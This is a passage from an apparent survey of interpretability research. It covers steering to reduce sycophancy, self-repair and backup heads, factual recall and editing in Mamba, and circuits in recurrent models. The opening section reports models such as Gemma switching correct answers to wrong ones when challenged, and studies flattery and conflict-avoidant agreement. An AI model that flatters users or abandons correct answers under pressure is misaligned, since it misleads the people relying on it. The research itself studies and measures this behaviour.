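| No intervention | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Steering MLP outputs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Steering selected heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Random directions in heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |

In Gemma, probes on the residual stream and the MLP outputs were almost perfect, but steering there did not help. A probe can therefore detect a behaviour accurately in activations that are a poor place to change it. Steering the selected heads worked best in both models, but the result for Llama is less impressive given the controls, since random directions accounted for about a third of the reduction and a simple instruction for about half. Steering also helped less on other sets of questions, and on one of them Gemma's rate fell only from 52.4% to 51.5%.

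Making a model less likely to change its answers when challenged could also stop it from correcting real mistakes, as happened when researchers pruned weights linked to sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues found that Gemma changed 21% of its answers from right to wrong after a challenge, and another 11% from wrong to right. Their accuracy figures imply that steering largely preserved these corrections in Llama and made them more common in Gemma, so it seems to have done more than make the models repeat their first answers.

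### Several kinds of sycophancy

The weak transfer from factual challenges to survey opinions suggests that sycophancy may not be a single behaviour. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three possible modes in Gemma 2 9B: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval through flattery, and to avoid conflict. These names describe styles of response and don't imply that the model has such motives. They tested the model in 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a neutral system prompt and with three that described the modes.

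The answers were often hard to tell apart, but from layer 14 onwards a probe could identify the mode from the model's internal state with 100% accuracy. Each mode had its own system prompt, which makes this result less surprising. Accuracy was still 96.7% without those prompts, in situations written to produce each mode. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have picked up regularities in the text of those situations.

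They next looked for directions that capture each mode, and tested whether these were sufficient and necessary. Adding eight directions to the model's state under the neutral prompt reproduced 98% of the shift towards flattery, 86% of the shift towards warmth and 40% of the shift towards avoiding conflict. To measure necessity, they removed the directions from a sycophantic run and calculated

necessity = (D − D random) / (D whole − D random)

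where D is the resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities, D random is the change from removing random directions, and D whole is the change from setting the layer's entire state to zero. The result was below 0.07 for every mode. The directions can produce a mode, but the model seems able to maintain it without them. The scale is demanding, however. Zeroing an entire state disrupts grammar and everything else the model is doing, so a low score doesn't rule out a substantial effect on sycophancy itself.

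Jain and colleagues ablated each of the 96 attention heads in six layers and found 26 that mattered more for the warm mode than for the other two. No head was selective for avoiding conflict or for flattery, even though flattery was the easiest mode to produce with a few directions. Both rely on heads that all three modes share. Ablating the most important heads for the warm mode together caused less than 5% of the disruption possible at their layer. Jain and colleagues suggest targeting specific heads to reduce the warm mode and making broader changes to reduce the others, but the effects are so small that even reducing the warm mode may require changing more than its 26 heads.

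## Why can a behaviour survive the removal of its apparent source?

When Wang and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads, GPT-2 Small still did the indirect object task almost as well, because later components made up for most of the loss. This self-repair can make an important component look unimportant and can leave a behaviour in place after someone removes its apparent source.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

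Wang and colleagues repeated their search in the damaged model and picked out the eight heads that now affected the output most directly. They called these Backup Name Mover Heads, although only four closely resembled the originals. Of the other four, two copied both names equally and two favoured the wrong name.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these heads compensate. Removing the Name Movers lowered the lead from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the Name Movers while holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' extra contribution accounted for some of the repair.

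McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, on 1,209 prompts about facts. They ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer directly added to the logit of the model's original answer. In their examples, one later attention layer added more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

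Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might train it to keep working when damaged. But Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair even though its developers trained it without dropout, so there must be some other cause, at least in that model.

### How much of the loss is repaired?

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the answer's logit through the residual stream, without going through any later component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use it to define

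self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit. Ablating it removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model made up 60% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text. They found self-repair in the later layers of models of different sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Ablating the same head sometimes led to almost no repair and sometimes to so much that the model did better without the head.

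Part of the repair came from normalisation. Before a model converts its final state into logits, it divides that state by a number S, which is proportional to the state's overall size. Components often push in similar directions, so removing one tends to make the state smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

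If the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in the divisor could account for nearly all the repair in the earlier example, even if no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they consider the figure only a rough indication.

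They also found neurons that oppose the ablated head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, the model has repaired the other 0.7. On over 40% of the tokens where one head in Llama 7B mattered most, a single neuron repaired at least 10% of that head's direct effect.

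However, the neurons responsible changed with the text. In Pythia 160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Many other neurons also shifted slightly in both directions, and their effects largely cancelled out. Because the neurons varied so much and normalisation also contributed, Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

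Attention heads can also oppose one another. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small that Wang and colleagues had classed as a Negative Name Mover. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head attends to that word and lowers its logit. For example, it makes the model less likely to continue "All's fair in love and" with "love". When the Name Movers are ablated, the name is predicted less strongly, so the head suppresses it less. This head and a similar one in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the self-repair after an ablation of Name Movers. The backup heads contribute differently, by attending more to a name when the Name Movers stop copying it.

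### Each ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a general explanation, which earlier experiments could not reveal because they only compared a model before and after an ablation. Those two measurements can't distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to the other's signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied a component's signal gradually.

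Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, and the researchers kept the pairs that the model judged correctly. They used only the weights to select neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words related to truth. One or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, had a surprisingly large effect. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement cut the correct verdict's lead over the incorrect one by 52.7% to 56.6%. This swap reverses the core's signal, so removing the signal would presumably reduce the lead by less.

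To compare interventions, Ahmad and colleagues put them all on one scale. Let a be a core neuron's normal activation, m the midpoint between its activations on the two partner statements, and v the value that the experimenter gives it. In a form equivalent to theirs, the dose is

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

The dose measures how much of the neuron's signal remains. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about whether the statement is true, and −1 gives it the partner's activation.

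Any ablation that sets the neuron to some value has a dose, even if the experimenter doesn't know it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −3 for the true statement, which would reverse the signal, and +3 for the false one, which would triple it.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured each later component's contribution, which is how far the correct verdict's lead falls when that component alone receives its value for the partner statement. They did this with the core held at different doses, and found that for most components

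contribution = own effect + gain × dose

A component's own effect doesn't depend on the core's signal. Its gain describes how strongly it responds to that signal, and in which direction. Components with a positive gain are relays, which pass on the core's influence, and those with a negative gain are counterweights, which work against it. One counterweight in Gemma 2 9B had a fitted own effect of −0.33 logits on true statements and a gain of −0.73.

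| Dose | Core's signal | Counterweight's contribution according to the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | −1.06 |
| 0.5 | Half removed | −0.70 |
| 0 | Removed | −0.33 |
| −1 | Reversed | +0.40 |

This neuron was already opposing the core in the intact model, and its opposition weakened as the core's signal did, so its contribution rose by 0.73 from dose 1 to dose 0. Someone who compared only those two doses might mistake this rise for a reaction to the loss of the core.

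Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, though the proportions depend on how the researchers chose the directions. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was within 9% of the range of that direction's responses.

These intermediate doses are the main evidence that compensation comes from opposition that is always present, not from a response to damage. The components' contributions changed roughly in proportion to the dose, even at small reductions, which can happen without anything in the model detecting a failure. If a component switched on only after the core failed, its contribution should have stayed at its normal level until enough of the signal was gone, then risen.

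The gains also seem to reflect the connections between components in the trained models. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output weights tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. However, alignment predicted a direction's ordinary effect in the intact model about as well, so the relationship isn't specific to the gains.

### How far does the dose account reach?

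The law is an approximation. A curve through the three fitted doses predicted the withheld ones better than a straight line did, and the responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The main experiments also cover only one task, with a verdict read from a single token. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and switch on after an ablation.

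In the cases checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%, because removing a head often shrinks the model's final state, and swapping an activation for another natural value doesn't necessarily do so.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law in GPT-2 Small, using a different task and components that other researchers had already classified. They took the two Name Movers in layer 9 as the core and swapped the two names between sentences. This intervention could affect ten heads of the published circuit in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights: five backup heads, the remaining Name Mover, and McDougall and colleagues' copy-suppression head in layer 10. The copy-suppression head had a gain of −0.89, seven times as large as the next largest.

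Two other backup heads barely responded. The tenth head's response was curved because much of the core's influence reached this head, the second Negative Name Mover, through the copy-suppression head. Controlling the copy-suppression head along with the core made the response nearly straight.

This supports the dose account but also shows that "backup head" covers several kinds of behaviour. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mix. One backup head normally lowered the correct name's lead by 0.36 logits but raised it by 0.24 after the researchers ablated the Name Movers. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers had almost the same effect before and after the ablation.

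A counterweight can also have a net effect that supports the correct answer. If its own effect is 0.8 and its gain is −0.5, it adds 0.3 in the intact model and 0.8 when the core's signal is gone. Gong and colleagues' backup heads fit this pattern as a group, since they contributed 0.57 in the intact model and their contribution grew as the researchers ablated more of the Name Movers.

The law describes how compensation varies but doesn't explain why training produces it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a "done" signal that holds the later ones back. Backup heads begin to copy names when they receive the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, which supports this explanation. A "done" signal would show up as a negative gain, so the explanation is compatible with the law.

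### What this means for disabling a circuit

Self-repair makes ablation a poor measure of how much a component contributes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched one Name Mover Head in both directions. Restoring it in a corrupted run raised the correct name's lead by 2.58 logits, but corrupting it in a clean run lowered the lead by only 0.29. Among GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, it ranked first by restoration and twelfth by corruption. Restoration, however, underrates heads that detect repeated names, scoring them near zero because their output is useful only if other heads are working too.

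Automatic searches can miss redundant components for the same reason. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, gives the example of a small artificial network in which either of two heads can produce the output. ACDC deletes the first head because the output doesn't change, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit contains only the second head, but removing that head from the full network would not change the output either. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) recovers such alternatives by combining both directions of patching. Rushing and Nanda point out that repair is usually incomplete, so the most important components still tend to stand out, and the problem mainly affects components near the threshold.

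The dose account also helps explain why different kinds of ablation disagree. Mean ablation has a dose near 0 on average, but not for every sentence. The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and 40% of sentence pairs fell outside that range for one of the two Name Movers in layer 9, compared with 8% for the other. Resample ablation is even less predictable. In a balanced true/false task, about half the replacement values come from a statement of the same kind and change little, while the rest come from the opposite kind and roughly reverse the signal. A developer who compares components by ablating them may therefore be comparing different doses. Zero ablation also alters normalisation the most, and it sometimes raises the correct answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding it or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

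If several components can support a behaviour, a developer may have to remove them together. Ablating the Name Movers along with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Testing every combination is impractical, since even GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues therefore start from a set of components already known to matter. They measure the effect of ablating every other head before and after removing that set, then look for the heads whose effect grows most. This ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also tried removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, but this did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on removing the right heads. The method is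 less established elsewhere. Its scores agreed with independent measurements of repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

The dose law suggests which of the compensating components to remove. At a dose of 0, each component has only its own effect. A component with a positive effect still supports the behaviour and should go too, but one with a negative effect still holds the behaviour back, so removing it would strengthen the behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this as a way to disable anything, and they leave recovery after unlearning to future work.

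Removing more components can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit, which lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 logits. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads normally help the model choose the correct name, but with the circuit gone they push it towards the wrong one.

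## Are facts recalled in the same place in a model without attention?

Almost all the evidence on stored facts comes from Transformers, so the last subject token and the MLP layers might matter only because of how Transformers are built. This can be checked in Mamba, a language model that has no attention heads or separate MLP layers but performs about as well as Transformers of similar size. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) repeated the main recall and editing experiments on it. Recall in Mamba depends on the same token and a similar order of layers, but no single type of component is responsible for the lookup.

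### How Mamba works

When a Transformer processes a new token, its attention heads can look back at every earlier token, so the model has to store something for each of them. Mamba, a state-space model, instead keeps information about earlier tokens in a state of fixed size, which it updates after every token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes this as compressing the context. A small state makes the model fast, but later tokens can't use anything the state has lost.

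Mamba divides its input into many channels, each with a small state of its own. For one channel, the update at token t is

stateₜ = Aₜ × stateₜ₋₁ + Bₜ × xₜ

outputₜ = Cₜ × stateₜ

where xₜ is the channel's input. Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C for every token. Mamba calculates them from the current input, so it can store an important word and ignore a filler such as "um". In the simplest case, A is 1 − u and B is u, where u is between 0 and 1. If the state is 4 and the new input is 10, a u of 0.1 gives a new state of 4.6, which mostly preserves the past. A u of 0.9 gives 9.4, which mostly replaces it.

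The whole model is a stack of identical blocks, each of which reads from the residual stream and adds to it. A block has five steps:

1. Two matrices, W_a and W_g, each turn the residual stream's vector into one twice as long. This creates two paths.
2. On the first path, a convolution mixes each token with the three before it, and a nonlinear function follows.
3. The state-space step updates the state and produces an output, s.
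4. On the second path, a nonlinear function turns the vector into a gate, g. The block multiplies s by g, element by element.
5. A third matrix, the output projection W_o, converts the product to the original length, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

Only the convolution and the state-space step move information between tokens, so they do the job of attention. The gate and the output projection resemble parts of an MLP, but they work on the output of the state-space step and are not a separate layer. Most of a block's parameters are in the three matrices. Gu and Dao replace each Transformer layer with two blocks, which keeps the number of parameters roughly the same.

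Recalling a fact from the weights is different from recalling something stated earlier in the prompt. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* that Mamba learns a form of hashing to recall information from the prompt.

### The same two sites

Sen Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 blocks, with Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of the same size with 32 layers. They used 400 facts from six relations, including countries' capitals and athletes' sports. For the corrupted run, they replaced the subject with one that has a different answer. For example, replacing "Michael Jordan" with "Pelé" in "Michael Jordan professionally played" changes the answer from "basketball" to "soccer".

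Restoring single states of the residual stream in Mamba revealed the same early and late sites that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. Both prompts used real names, so the early site is not just a product of the noise used in the original causal traces.

The change from one site to the other was abrupt. States at the last subject token had a strong effect up to about layer 46 and almost none after it. Restoring a state at the end of the prompt beyond layer 46 recovered all the lost probability. Pythia showed a similar but less sharp division between layers.

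The two architectures differed when Sen Sharma and colleagues restored the outputs of particular components, ten neighbouring layers at a time.

| Output restored | Effect at the last subject token | Effect at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, MLP layers | Strong | Weak |
| Transformer, attention layers | Weak | Strong |
| Mamba, state-space step (s) | Weak | Strong |
| Mamba, gate (g) | Weak | Weaker |
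| Mamba, whole block | Strong | Strong |

The state-space step behaves like attention, as its function suggests. But nothing in Mamba behaves like the Transformer's MLP layers, which have a strong effect at the early site and little at the late one. The gate comes closest, but its effect is very small even at the early site. A ten-layer window covers nearly a third of Pythia's layers and less than a sixth of Mamba's, so the method may underestimate the gate's effect, but probably not by enough to hide a component as important as Pythia's MLP layers.

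### Which part of the block performs the lookup?

To find out what Mamba does with the subject's state, Sen Sharma and colleagues adapted the test that had linked the MLP layers to recall in GPT-2 XL. They restored a state at the last subject token while keeping one part of the blocks there at its corrupted values, then checked whether the model still recovered the answer.

In Mamba, holding any of the three outputs greatly weakened the effect of states before layers 27 to 28. Holding the whole block's output weakened it most, followed by the gate and then the state-space step. At the end of the prompt, holding either the block's output or the state-space step weakened the effect of states from layers 47 to 50.

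Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the output projection is central to both stages of recall. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A block affects the residual stream only through its output, so holding that output fixed also cancels any contribution from the other two parts and will usually do more damage than holding either of them fixed.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to isolate the output projection, W_o, by taking the effect of restoring the whole block and subtracting the separate effects of restoring s and g. Much of the effect at the early site remained, and they attribute it to W_o. But the block multiplies s by g, so the separate effects need not add up to the joint one. Suppose s is 2 and g is 3 in the clean run, and both are 1 in the corrupted run. Their product is 6 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted one. Restoring s alone raises the corrupted product by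 1, restoring g alone raises it by 2, and restoring both raises it by 5. Subtracting 1 and 2 from 5 leaves 2, even though this example has no output projection. The remainder they found could come partly from the same interaction.

The multiplication may also explain why no single component of Mamba specialises in the early site. A Transformer adds the outputs of its attention and MLP layers to the residual stream separately, so an experimenter can restore one without the other. Mamba multiplies the outputs of its two branches together, so neither branch has any effect without the other.

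### Editing each matrix

ROME can in principle treat any matrix as a memory that maps keys to values, not just one in an MLP layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues applied it to W_a, W_g and W_o in turn, at every layer, on the first 2,000 records of CounterFact. Edits to each matrix got high overall scores across a range of early and middle layers, much as edits to MLP layers do in Pythia.

Edits to W_o gave the best overall results, with better generalisation and competitive specificity. The gate's matrix, W_g, had seemed the most natural target because the gate's small effect is mostly at the last subject token and its output, like an MLP layer's, doesn't pass through the step that moves information between tokens. Edits to W_g worked in many layers, but efficacy and generalisation dropped suddenly in some of the middle ones. On their project page, Sen Sharma and colleagues describe W_g as unpredictable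 after layer 30. Edits to W_a generalised poorly in the early layers.

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that editing W_o works well because of the division between earlier and later layers. This might explain which layers work, but not why W_o works better than the other matrices in the same layers. A simpler explanation is that the block adds the output of W_o directly to the residual stream, so ROME can write almost any vector there. A change to W_g passes through a nonlinear function and is then multiplied by s, so it has little effect wherever s is close to zero.

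Successful edits to W_o are therefore weak evidence that it stores the facts, for the same reason as in Transformers. The results by layer are more informative. Edits to both W_g and W_o generalised less well after about layer 43, shortly before the last subject token stops affecting the answer. An edit at that token presumably comes too late once the model has moved the information elsewhere.

### From the subject to the answer

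Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps could approximate how Mamba selects a fact from the subject's representation. For each of 26 factual relations, they built a map from five examples. For 10 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia, the maps retrieved the correct answer for more than half of the facts. In both models, they did badly on relations with many possible answers. Mamba's representations of facts therefore seem about as linear as a Transformer's, with the same variation between relations.

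The model also has to carry the answer to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues had studied this in Transformers by blocking attention from one token to another, which requires changing only one entry in each head's table of attention weights. Mamba has no such table, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, show that the state-space step can be rewritten as one. Applying the update rule three times, starting from an empty state, gives

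output₃ = C₃A₃A₂B₁ × x₁ + C₃A₃B₂ × x₂ + C₃B₃ × x₃

The coefficient of x₁ acts as the attention weight from token 3 to token 1. If every A is 0.5 and every B and C is 1, the weights on tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Each channel has its own table of these weights, so Mamba has about a thousand times as many tables as a Transformer.

Removing the first term does not completely block token 1 from token 3, because the convolution has already mixed some of token 1 into x₂ and x₃, and that information can still arrive through their terms. An experimenter can't simply subtract this share, because a nonlinear function follows the convolution, so the result is no longer a sum with one part for each token. When Sen Sharma and colleagues removed only the direct term, Mamba could often still use the token they had tried to block.

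They therefore used a less precise method. At a chosen token, they replaced the input to the convolution with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which stops the token from passing information to any later token in that layer. They did this in windows of ten layers for 700 facts.

- Blocking all the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer most in two places. The first was in the early layers, where the model has to combine the parts of a name. The second was in layers 43 to 48, where it seems to send information about the subject to later tokens.
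- Blocking only the last subject token had a clear effect around layers 20 and 21. Sen Sharma and colleagues take this as the point by which the model needs to have recognised the full name.
- Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by up to 50% in the early and middle layers.

The late effect of the subject fits the results from patching and editing, which also place the change between layers 43 and 48. However, blocking a token affects every token between it and the end of the prompt, so this method can't show which information goes directly to the last position.

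### Mamba-2 and direct blocking

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to the more precise method, setting the hidden attention between chosen tokens to zero in nine neighbouring layers at a time and leaving the convolution alone. They tested several sizes of Mamba, Falcon-Mamba (another model with the same architecture) and Mamba-2. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, designed Mamba-2 around a mathematical link between state-space models and attention, which makes its hidden attention easier to interpret. The main comparison with GPT-2 used 672 CounterFact facts that all the models completed correctly.

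In every model, blocking the subject from the last position lowered the probability of the correct answer most clearly in layers somewhat past the middle. Llama 3 and Mistral showed the same pattern. The leak through the convolution would make blocking look less harmful than it is, so it doesn't undermine this result. The leak would matter more if blocking had no effect, because the information might still have arrived through the convolution.

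The results differed for the relation's tokens. GPT-2 depended heavily on direct information from them in its first layers and less in later ones, whereas the Mamba models depended on it only in later layers. This seems to conflict with Sen Sharma and colleagues' finding that blocking these tokens does damage in earlier layers, but they blocked information from reaching any later token, while Endy and colleagues blocked only the direct route to the last token. Both findings could be right if Mamba first combines the relation's words and later sends the result to the last token.

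Unlike the Mamba models, transformers also depended on the first token of the prompt, probably because of how attention weights are normalised. In the original Mamba, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues do not explain this result. It suggests that blocking can do more than withhold information from the model, which is a reason for caution about the other results too.

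They then compared channels that forget quickly with channels that forget slowly. Blocking only the slowest third between the subject and the last token had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, and blocking the fastest third had almost no effect. The update rule would predict this, because a channel that keeps 90% of its state at each token still has 59% of it after five tokens, while one that keeps 10% has 0.001%. The result narrows down which channels carry the subject's information but doesn't identify that information.

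### The same token, but different components

An earlier paper, *RWKV* (2023), introduced another recurrent model and includes a causal trace of a single fact, the location of the Eiffel Tower, in a version with 430 million parameters. The model retrieved "Paris" in layer 4, just after "The Eiffel", and carried it forward mostly in layer 20. At the last word of the prompt, the information passed to the final layer. Retrieval came slightly before the end of the name, as it did for "Windows Media Player" in GPT-2 XL, because "Eiffel" already identifies the tower. One fact can't establish a general pattern, but this result fits the order seen in Mamba.

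The best-supported similarity is the token position where the models recall facts. In Mamba, patching, editing and blocking all show that the subject's tokens matter until well past the middle of the network, and Endy and colleagues confirmed the last part of this sequence in other models. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that next-token prediction leads to this arrangement. The evidence that the same type of component holds the facts is much weaker. Mamba has no counterpart to the MLP layers, and even Transformers differ from one another, since most Qwen models seem to rely on early attention layers instead. The evidence for Qwen is mixed, because *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* also reports that holding those attention layers at their corrupted values made little difference.

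An engineer who wants to change a fact in a new recurrent model could therefore start at the last subject token in the early and middle layers, but would have to test which matrix to edit. The best choice in Mamba may not be the best in Mamba-2, because Mamba-2 adds a normalisation step just before the output projection, W_o (*Transformers to SSMs*, 2024). This step changes the keys that an edit to W_o would use. Endy and colleagues did not test any edits.

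## Do other circuits carry over to recurrent and hybrid models?

Mamba might recall facts much as a Transformer does but handle other tasks differently. Researchers have also looked in recurrent models for the components that track grammar, copy names and continue repeated text. Some of this work predates the study of circuits in Transformers.

### Two units that track grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network widely used before Transformers. Their model had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia. They examined how it chooses between "greets" and "greet" in sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy", where the subject is singular but the noun closest to the verb is plural.

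Each unit stores a value called its cell, which it updates at every word:

cellₜ = fₜ × cellₜ₋₁ + iₜ × candidateₜ

outputₜ = oₜ × tanh(cellₜ)

The gates f, i and o, each between 0 and 1, set how much of its old value the unit keeps, how much of the new candidate it adds and how much it outputs. A unit can carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb if it stores the number at "boy" (i near 1, f near 0) and keeps it unchanged at "cars" (i near 0, f near 1).

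Lakretz and colleagues set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn. Only two of them, when zeroed, consistently brought accuracy on the hardest sentences close to guessing. One mattered only for singular subjects and the other only for plural ones. In the table, a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Accuracy (%) | Intact | Singular unit zeroed | Plural unit zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | 100 | – | – |
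| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| "The boys near the cars greet" | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| Natural sentences | 93.9 | – | 75.3 |

The gates of both units opened and closed almost exactly as the task requires. Another unit, whose activity tracked the main clause, had strong connections to both. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) suggests that such units may signal when to store the number and when to release it.

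This is unusually strong evidence that a single unit is necessary for a behaviour, because the researchers tested every other unit in the same way and replicated the key findings in models trained with other random seeds. In BERT, by comparison, suppressing the neurons associated with grammar rarely changed the answer. A single unit may matter so much in an LSTM because the model has to carry forward whether the subject is singular or plural, whereas a Transformer can attend to the subject when it reaches the verb.

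Even so, the importance of the two units depends on the sentence. Zeroing either one did little harm when the verb directly followed the subject. Other units carry number over short distances, but they track the most recent noun, so after "the boy near the cars" they wrongly favour a plural verb.

### The indirect object task in Mamba

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the circuit behind a harder version of the indirect object task in a model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. The first sentence of a typical prompt introduces three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren. The second begins "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", and the model should complete it with "Lucas". The model got about 96% of such prompts right.

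The researchers replaced one layer's input at a time with its value from a prompt with a different answer, and this had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39. Setting a single layer's output to zero also did the most damage at these two layers. The researchers could remove about half of all the layers with little loss of accuracy.

They next tested which layers must move information between tokens. They blocked the relevant information in every layer, then restored one layer at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. Every set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it probably works mostly on each token separately.

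In layer 39, the convolution moves each name forward by one position. The state-space step therefore receives "Lucas" at the token after "Lucas". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used this to control the answer. They averaged the input to this step over many examples of each name, then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another name. The model's preference changed to the intended name more than 95% of the time.

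The averages were interchangeable among the three names in the first sentence, but much less so between those names and their repeats in the second. An earlier layer must therefore already have marked the repeats in some way. In GPT-2 Small, the Duplicate Token Heads mark them, but it is not yet known which part of Mamba does. It is also unclear how the layers after 39 turn the result into an answer.

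Automatic circuit discovery also worked. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients instead of testing each one, and kept the fewest edges that gave 85% accuracy. They then applied ACDC to the parts inside each layer. The final circuit reached 88% accuracy on new examples and contained the same one-position shift. However, their first graph treats each layer as a single node, so it has 1,225 edges, compared with the 11,611 or more used for GPT-2 Small. A circuit in such a coarse graph shows less about how the computation works.

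Mamba's layer 39 looks like a better target than GPT-2's Name Mover Heads, whose removal barely affected the task. But a whole layer is much larger than a few heads, so this doesn't show that Mamba is less redundant. The researchers also studied only one task, and removing the layer might damage many others.

### Induction, one token late

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found the same shift in another circuit. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", language models tend to predict "B", a pattern known as induction. In Transformers, one attention head records at B that the previous token was A. A second head, active at the later A, uses this record to find B and copy it.

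In a 24-layer Mamba with 130 million parameters, the researchers used path patching to replace the state just before the second A with one from a text with a different B. In layer 17, this lowered B's logit by 8 to 10, depending on the distance between the two As. The drop was only 0.7 to 2 in layer 20, and most other layers had little effect. Replacing layer 17's state-space input at the token after B lowered the logit by 9 to 17, while replacing it at B itself changed almost nothing. The convolution combines A and B at the token after B, and the state carries the result forward.

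Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that both architectures implement the same algorithm, apart from this "off-by-one" difference. Their comparison is qualitative, and neither they nor Ensign and Garriga-Alonso know why Mamba delays the information. Because of the delay, a researcher who transferred a Transformer experiment to Mamba and patched the state-space input at the original token would wrongly conclude that the layer had no role.

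### How similar are the features?

A circuit can carry over even if the two models represent text differently, so Wang, Ge and colleagues also compared the models' internal features. They chose Pythia-160M as the Transformer because it has the same training data and tokeniser as their Mamba model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer. They recorded how active each feature was on a million tokens of web text, and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it.

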